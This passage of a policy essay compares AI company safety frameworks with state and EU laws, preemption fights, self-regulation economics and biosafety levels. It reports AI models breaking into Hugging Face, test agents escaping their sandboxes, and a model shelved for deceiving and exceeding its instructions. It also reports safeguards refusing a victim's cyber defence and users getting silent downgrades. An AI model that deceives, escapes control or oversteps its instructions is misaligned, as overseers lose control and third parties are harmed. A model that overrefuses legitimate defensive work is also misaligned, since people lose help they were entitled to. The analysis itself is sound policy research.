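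When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed. New York then built its law on California's, according to the California State Senate.

The laws differ more on the duties that give outsiders some power over a company, as this comparison based on CSIS's analysis shows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
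|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly as a summary |
| **Report serious incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Protect whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Basic measures, backed by a separate EU directive |
| **Use outside evaluators** | Only disclose whether it did | Only disclose whether it did | Yes, with exceptions |
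| **Be able to shut a model down completely** | No | No | No |

California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The EU Code kept it, but a developer can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Among the American laws, only Illinois's requires audits. Amodei had described a future of testing and auditing, but California and New York mostly adopted the prototype frameworks' documentation requirements.

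They also left out the most forceful part of the early frameworks, the promise to stop. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own document but doesn't require it to halt when a model reaches a threshold. This makes a company's published promises more binding, which also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic argued the opposite when it endorsed the law, saying that without it, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law didn't prevent that change, but it probably didn't cause it either, since Anthropic had other reasons and keeps a separate document for compliance.

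CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Perhaps lawmakers found the frameworks a useful model, or the industry could defeat anything that went beyond them. There is some evidence for both explanations. CSIS attributes the similarity of the rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in one process after another. Some important details came from elsewhere. For example, the computing power threshold in most of the American bills came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Lawmakers took much of their content from the frameworks, and in most states they went little further than the frameworks did.

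### What the companies told California

The first serious test was SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut their models down completely and submit to outside audits. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

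Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Its requests included removing the customer checks, dropping a planned state division for frontier models, and limiting penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Legislators accepted many of the changes. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

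The request about penalties is hard to reconcile with the claim that the frameworks are prototypes for law. An if-then commitment is meant to make a company act before anyone is in danger, but under Anthropic's version a developer could have ignored its own protocol without penalty until the danger was imminent. Amodei later told KQED that he had worried about precise tests becoming outdated in a fast-moving field, and Anthropic's trouble with its own tests supports that concern. This is a reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but it doesn't explain why a company should escape a penalty for ignoring rules it wrote itself.

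OpenAI opposed the bill outright, arguing that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It pointed to the voluntary commitments, Biden's executive order and the new US AI Safety Institute as signs that the federal government was already acting. It proposed leaving subjects such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centres to the states.

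Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He added that he was only asking large developers to do what they had already committed to do, Techyes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress* reports. OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a new state board, but it named no safety duty that it thought mistaken. Anyone who saw the frameworks as prototypes for law should have found the bill's substance easy to support. The federal alternative also proved fragile, because President Trump revoked Biden's order five months later. OpenAI couldn't have known that in August 2024, but it could have known that a president can cancel an executive order and that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

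Meta's objection was more specific. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, complained of a mandate "to meet standards that don’t exist" and unrealistic duties for open-source developers. He had a point about open-source models, since Meta can't shut down copies on other people's computers. His complaint about standards is less convincing because Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in May, promising to set its own thresholds. Google also sent Wiener its concerns, ThePrint reports. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law limited to the largest models might give the public false confidence.

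Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced most of the earlier bill's technical duties with disclosure requirements. Anthropic endorsed it and asked for additions, including more detail about developers' tests and authority for regulators to update the rules.

OpenAI tried to narrow California's requirements. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication, and that some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. Both arguments are reasonable. But under his wording a company would comply by signing an agreement, whether or not it kept to it, and the federal agreements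 were voluntary, so a developer could have satisfied a binding state law with a voluntary promise. Of everything in the companies' letters on these bills, this proposal comes closest to replacing law with self-regulation.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and tougher cybersecurity throughout development. In September it endorsed four more California bills, one of which would require independent risk assessments, according to Nair of the news site Forkast.

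By then OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring, so the law would mainly have imposed new costs on others. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the law could become a "moat" against smaller rivals. Even so, this is how a prototype is supposed to work. OpenAI learned from an accident that a safeguard was necessary, adopted it, and asked the state to require it of everyone.

### The European Code and money for elections

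The EU Code was easier to sign for companies that already had frameworks. CSIS cites a study by Oxford researchers who found a great deal of agreement between several of those frameworks and the Code's safety chapter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in the summer of 2025, though Google said it still feared that European rules would slow the development of AI. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

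The Act still applies to Meta, but by refusing to sign the Code, Meta gave up the simplest way to show that it complies. The Code also covers copyright and documentation, so Meta may have objected to something other than the safety chapter. But xAI signed the safety chapter alone, and Meta could have done the same.

The companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, campaigns for light regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among its main backers, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Brockman gave his own money, so this isn't strictly OpenAI's position, but it makes the company's support for such laws less convincing. Meta set up its own groups to back state candidates who favour the AI industry. Anthropic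 gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

The table sets the four companies' positions side by side. The last column concerns preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code (2025) | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Sought changes, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed it | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; drafted a bill in 2026 that would override state frontier laws |
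| **OpenAI** | Opposed it | Lobbied against it; asked California to strengthen it in 2026 | Signed | Asked in 2025 for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
| **Google** | Raised concerns | Made little public comment | Signed, with reservations | Asked in 2025 for federal law to override state rules on frontier models |
| **Meta** | Objected, especially on behalf of open models | Called it a positive step in September 2025 | Refused | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, the Financial Times reported in June 2025 |

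Anthropic's behavior best fits the claim that the frameworks are prototypes for law, and Meta's fits it least. SB 1047 went beyond the companies' own practice, while the two later sets of rules, SB 53 and the Code, resembled it. Each company was friendlier to at least one of the later two than to SB 1047.

### Preemption and Anthropic's leaked bill

Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. Each state could define the same risk differently, and developers would then spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety. But a federal law that overrides state laws makes the public safer only if its own rules are at least as good. A ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them would leave companies governed only by their own frameworks.

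In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). Congress dropped the proposal.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a compromise, the Great American AI Act, which would impose federal duties on developers and override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework the same week (Khan,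 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said that month that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic then wrote its own bill. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check developers' models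 and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. He found Anthropic's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research better. But evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin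 thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Earlier in the year the defence secretary had threatened it with penalties, and in June the government barred people who weren't US citizens from using its Mythos and Fable models. A company with that experience may reasonably distrust an official who can block a product without showing evidence to a judge. But this doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Anthropic's policy forbids outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, while the draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

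It also doesn't explain why the draft was so rigid. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI changed. Anthropic would have remained free to revise its own framework under its draft, but the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, and the states could no longer have filled the gap.

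In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic, a company known for promoting safety, as now on the defensive. Anthropic then gave way on the preemption wording, which Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, called "not precise enough" and promised to revise. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. In November Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training, which goes further than the draft did. Preemption has meanwhile lost support in Congress. By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stronger state laws, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

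### How voluntary rules can forestall a law

Economists have studied companies that regulate themselves to avoid something stricter. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published the best-known model in 2000, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They had pollution in mind, and their model has three steps:

1. Companies decide how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign costs money, time and expertise.
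3. If there is a campaign, both sides lobby, and the government sets a standard.

Companies can anticipate how the public will respond to voluntary safeguards. In an invented example, a law is worth 10 points to the public, and winning it takes effort equal to 4 points. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 6 points. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth 7 points, a law would add only 3 more and still take 4 points of effort to win, so nobody campaigns. In general, companies prevent a campaign by offering safeguards worth slightly more than the value of the law minus the effort of winning it.

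Both sides gain in this example, because the public has 7 points instead of 6 and the companies provide 7 instead of 10. Protection is weaker than it would be under the law, but the public saves the cost of fighting for it. Maxwell and his colleagues worked out conditions under which such a bargain leaves everyone better off. They also used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where membership was higher.

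The bargain can go wrong in two ways that matter for AI. First, the public may overestimate the safeguards. If it believes they are worth 7 when they are worth 3, it doesn't campaign and ends up 3 points worse off than if it had. Pollution is fairly easy to measure, but outsiders can rarely tell how well an AI developer's filter or security system works. Second, companies might withdraw the safeguards once the political opportunity has passed. A factory will usually keep a scrubber it has installed, but a developer can rewrite its framework in a few weeks.

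Preemption also lowers the offer needed to prevent a campaign. If campaigners can no longer turn to a state legislature and have to go to Congress, winning a law might take 8 points of effort instead of 4. Companies then need to offer only slightly more than 2 points. A company that lobbies against state laws therefore reduces how much it has to promise voluntarily, even if it sincerely prefers a national standard. If lawmakers treat the frameworks as the most they can ask for, and this lowers the value of the law from 10 points to 8, the necessary offer falls from about 6 to about 4.

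The history of the frameworks partly fits the model. Companies published them in 2023 and 2024, when governments were pressing for action. As Washington lost interest in regulation, Google weakened its promise to put work on hold, OpenAI made outside checks optional and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing suggests a connection, but competition and experience would also explain these changes, and Anthropic gave both as reasons. The model's main prediction, that frameworks would prevent legislation, has failed so far, at least outside Congress. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all legislated after the companies had published their frameworks. The more realistic worry is that the frameworks made these laws weaker.

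### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers evidence on whether voluntary rules change behaviour. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that every member had to adopt. The association didn't expel or fine members that fell short, and at first it didn't require outside checks.

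Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using a federal register of toxic releases to follow more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and line of business. This let them compare members with similar companies outside the programme.

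Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

The warning applies only partly to AI. A careless chemical company could hide among more than a hundred members, while the four frontier developers each publish a framework under their own name, and journalists compare them line by line. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's pause on Astra also show that the frameworks have had some effect. On the other hand, the chemical companies shared a code, whereas each AI developer writes its own. The study measured routine pollution, so it can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. The AI frameworks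 address disasters of that kind, which are too rare to count.

King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 law, which Congress passed after Bhopal, made plants report their emissions to a public register. The chemical companies' own accounts of Responsible Care would not have shown that members were falling behind. AI has no such register. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state, and researchers would need to see comparable reports from every developer to tell whether companies with the strictest frameworks have fewer accidents.

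## Are strong safeguards compatible with rapid progress?

A company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise if keeping it costs little. The four developers therefore have good reason to argue that safety and progress go together, and their argument combines three claims:

- A developer can add strong safeguards without losing customers.
- If a developer may not build a more powerful model until it can make that model safe, it has a strong reason to solve the safety problem.
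- Safety work can keep up with AI, so developers need to slow down only briefly, if at all.

When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, it assured customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". It would pause training if its safety work fell behind, but it expected the prospect of a pause to push staff to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling", meaning building more powerful models. Staff could also use the strongest models they had already made safe to help protect the next ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written later that year, called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic accepted that it might have to slow down, but it treated slowing down as a temporary exception.

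Google DeepMind was less optimistic. In 2024 Dragan and colleagues conceded that safeguards could slow innovation, and they wanted "the optimal balance" between reducing risks and encouraging access and innovation. Meta came closest to suggesting that safeguards and progress don't conflict. In February 2025 it said its framework would "maximize the benefits" of its models while guarding against the most serious risks, and that a balanced approach to risk would help keep the United States competitive. OpenAI also stressed benefits that year, but its framework included an instruction to halt development of a Critical model. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that its responsibilities required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient".

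### What the safeguards cost in computing

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it expected the filters to add "only moderate compute overhead". In February 2026 it wrote that it had put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but gave no figure. Two research papers by its staff are more precise.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The paper described the system as practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that these same increases in computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. A developer's claim that its current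 safeguards are practical should probably be treated with some caution until the next version comes out.

The next version needed much less computing. Its first stage is a simple detector that uses the model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so checking every exchange takes almost no extra computing. The detector passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate AI classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, and it needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters. If that generation added about as much computing as the 2025 system, the new filters would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model (0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%). Testers also found serious weaknesses in the new system less often.

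The claim that safeguards are affordable is well supported for filters against biological and chemical weapons. But these filters screen conversations for a narrow class of dangerous information. OpenAI's newer monitoring is more difficult because it involves checking agents' actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) it covers. Constantin overstated this by describing it as a fifth of the machine. Adding 20 units of monitoring to every 100 units monitored makes monitoring a sixth of the combined total, and OpenAI doesn't monitor everything. If the monitored work took up 30% of the company's computing, a figure invented for illustration, monitoring would add about 6% to the company's overall use.

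That is still a large expense, and OpenAI may struggle to reduce it as quickly as Anthropic reduced the cost of its filters. Much of Anthropic's saving came from screening everything cheaply and examining only suspicious cases closely. OpenAI has presumably made that saving already, because its monitoring works the same way.

### Which customers notice

A model with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse a small group of users often. Suppose biologists send 0.5% of all queries to a model and receive all of its refusals. If the model refuses 0.05% of queries overall, it refuses 10% of theirs. The published figures also don't separate wrongly blocked queries from rightly blocked ones, so readers can't tell from them how often a filter stops legitimate work.

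A safeguard against hackers can wrongly block a victim's defense and send the victim to a competitor. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack. They refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

OpenAI expected similar trouble with Astra and warned users that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some long tasks unrelated to security. Forlini notes that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the customers it most wants in this field are among the most likely to trigger its safeguards.

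Anthropic has tried to soften the effect by giving customers a weaker answer rather than none. When the filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to the launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Even so, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

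Customers were angrier that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling them when it did so. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, Anthropic promised to show users every such downgrade. The company continued the downgrades, partly, it said, because its terms of service restrict the use of its models to build competing products. Some of the annoyance therefore came from Anthropic's efforts to protect its business rather than the public.

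Anthropic's strict filters don't seem to have hurt it much. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was winning the AI race. Its success shows that a developer can apply strict filters and still do well, at least if its models are good enough that customers tolerate the refusals.

The 2023 assurance about availability has held up less well. Anthropic didn't break it, because it covered only the uses of Claude at the time, but customers have since waited months for the Mythos models and will wait six weeks longer for the next one. Keeping the computing overhead of filters below 1% does not make up for these delays.

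### Do developers solve the problems that hold them up?

The cheaper filters are a good example of the incentive Anthropic described in 2023. Its policy required filters, and the first ones were expensive enough to get in the way, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to improve them. Anthropic's researchers then made them cheaper and stronger.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is an even clearer case. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work task by task to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays included the two-week training pause and the longer hold on its largest run. Researchers could resume their experiments only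 by meeting the new standards, which gave them a strong reason to help, and the largest run resumed before the end of August.

Engineers broadly know how to isolate a test system, but making a model honest is harder. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

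The good results from one version had not carried over to the next. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. That ability, its main attraction, may also have contributed to the problem, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

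OpenAI deserves credit for withholding the model, especially since its Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for deception. The delay seems to have been fairly short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If that model met the standard its predecessor had failed, the incentive to meet it worked in about seven weeks. But OpenAI set the standard and judged both models, so outsiders have to trust its judgment that the later model improved enough.

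When the safety problem is harder, a developer can change the condition instead of meeting it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write its ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research, such as how to show from a model's inner workings that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Nine months later, with the higher levels still largely undefined, it dropped its promise to pause. Commercial pressure to keep scaling encourages safety research while a developer thinks it can meet the condition, but encourages it to rewrite the policy once it no longer thinks so.

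### From an option to slow down to a need to slow down

In July 2026, many of the companies' own employees questioned whether safety work could keep up in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the day they published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the letter in full, reports 1,224 signatures a day later.

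The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI research done by AI would speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

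The signatures came disproportionately from Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Those are small minorities, though people who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it.

Who signed the letter matters more than the percentages. The signatories included Amodei, Jain, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who had co-written Google DeepMind's case for balance in 2024. Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, also signed, and her post is one of the two that can approve a release under Meta's April framework. Several of the people responsible for making safety keep up with progress evidently doubted that it always would. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI said only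 that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that investing in safety is no longer enough and that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He recalls that Anthropic had looked for a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. It wanted to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially", and to start a race to the top.

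Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He thinks this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face breach. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it, and notes that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

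Amodei also explains why he didn't support calls for a pause in 2023. His question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system would behave. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

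This reasonably explains why the same person could oppose a pause in 2023 and want a slower pace in 2026. But it complicates the idea that safety and progress go together. If slowing down is useful only once models are powerful, the right time to slow down is also when the models earn the most money and rivals have the most to gain by continuing.

Amodei has abandoned only one of the three claims, that developers don't need to slow down. He still thinks they can keep their customers, since he expects that they could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also still hopes that competition will reward safety. However, his argument weakens the claim about incentives too. Making safety a condition of scaling was supposed to help safety keep pace with scaling, and he now thinks safety needs extra time as well as extra effort.

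So far Anthropic has slowed down very little under this new policy. In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. At 14 days per model, Anthropic would need 26 generations of models to gain a year, and the real gain would be smaller because staff could continue the research with older models. Amodei called the promise an experiment and a first small step, which is fair, but 14 days per model is far less than the year or two he says would help.

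### Did the companies slow down only when danger became expensive?

A less flattering explanation for the change is that companies slowed down only when the risks began to hurt them. OpenAI's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their environments at least three times in three weeks before it slowed work on Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the delay began because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. A company that sells cybersecurity can lose a lot of business if people associate it with breaking into other firms. However, OpenAI also slowed Astra because of its own test results, and Astra had played no part in the breach.

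The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits either explanation. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it had little need to release another model right away.

Karpf is suspicious of Anthropic for a different reason. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown across the industry could help it stay ahead. Karpf allows that Amodei may be sincere, but doesn't think the industry should police itself.

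Some of Anthropic's record is harder to explain by self-interest. When it endorsed the employees' letter, it cited research on self-improving AI that it had published in June, before the Hugging Face breach. It had also held back the Mythos models since February, although customers wanted them, no public accident had forced it to wait, and most victims of a cyberattack would have been strangers. But a company whose model enabled a major attack could expect lawsuits and stricter laws, so waiting may still have been in Anthropic's interest.

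The best test of the two explanations is a release that would benefit the company while other people bore most of the harm. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if a developer withheld such a model before any accident and kept withholding it after a rival had released something similar. The suspicion of self-interest would look justified if developers quickly fixed deception that annoys customers but left dangers to strangers for later, or if they relaxed their new rules when the publicity faded.

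An assessor could learn more from internal records than from any public statement. With access to OpenAI's messages, for example, an assessor could check whether safety staff had asked the company to monitor the unreleased model before it attacked Hugging Face, and whether anyone had refused because of the cost.

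## Do comparisons with biosafety, aviation and finance support the case?

AI companies have compared their safety work with that of several industries that have outside checks, including laboratory biology, aviation, banking and stockbroking. These comparisons may show that a method works, such as matching precautions to danger. It is harder for them to show that a company should apply the method to itself, because in most of these industries a public body has the last word. An airline's motives for being careful, for example, matter less because somebody else inspects its aircraft.

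### How the biosafety levels work

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the four biosafety levels (BSLs) that American laboratories use for work with dangerous organisms. Each BSL is a set of practices, equipment and building features that adds to the level below. Summaries by Boston University and the trade publication Lab Manager describe the lowest and highest levels. The table compares all four with the ASLs that Anthropic published in September 2023.

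| Level | Biosafety: used for | Biosafety: main requirements | ASL: used for | ASL: main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Trained and supervised staff, who can work on open benches | Models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| **2** | Organisms that cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that could create a mist | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; usage rules; training to refuse harmful requests |
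| **3** | Organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward and does not recirculate | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; strong protection against misuse; intensive expert testing |
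| **4** | Exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, such as Ebola virus, and related agents of unknown risk | Sealed suits or cabinets; a shower on leaving; a separate building or isolated zone | Not defined | Not defined |

Two public bodies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, write the biosafety levels. Their manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, had more than 200 contributors. The manual changes slowly; according to Potts, in a presentation on the sixth edition, the previous revision dates from 2009 and work on the new one began in 2015. By contrast, Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years.

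The manual is only advice, and its foreword emphasises that it is not a regulatory document. But NIH makes its own guidelines on genetic research a condition of funding, so an institution that ignores them can lose its grants. Federal regulations also require anyone who holds "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, to have procedures sufficient to contain them. Holders "should consider" the manual when writing those procedures. A private laboratory with no NIH funding and no select agents can largely treat the manual as voluntary.

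In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its rules from genetic research to almost all laboratory work with biohazards, including privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). It planned to publish the final policy in the autumn (NIH, 2026).

### How a laboratory assigns an agent to a level

Biologists classify organisms separately from precautions. They assign each organism to one of four risk groups, based on how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, and whether people have immunity, vaccines or treatments. The risk group is a starting point for choosing a biosafety level, but the two numbers need not match. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office, explains that staff assess the risk of each experiment. Growing a virus in a sealed flask is safer than spraying the same virus into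 the air.

Suppose a university researcher wants to study a weakened form of a Risk Group 3 virus in a BSL-2 laboratory. Under NIH's draft, the researcher first assesses the risks of the virus, the modification and the planned procedures. The university's biosafety committee then makes its own assessment. The committee has at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the university, and members may not approve projects they take part in. Unless NIH has already allowed lower containment for this agent, the committee must send NIH evidence that the strain is weaker and get its agreement before approving the work. The committee can then require stricter precautions than NIH did, but not looser ones.

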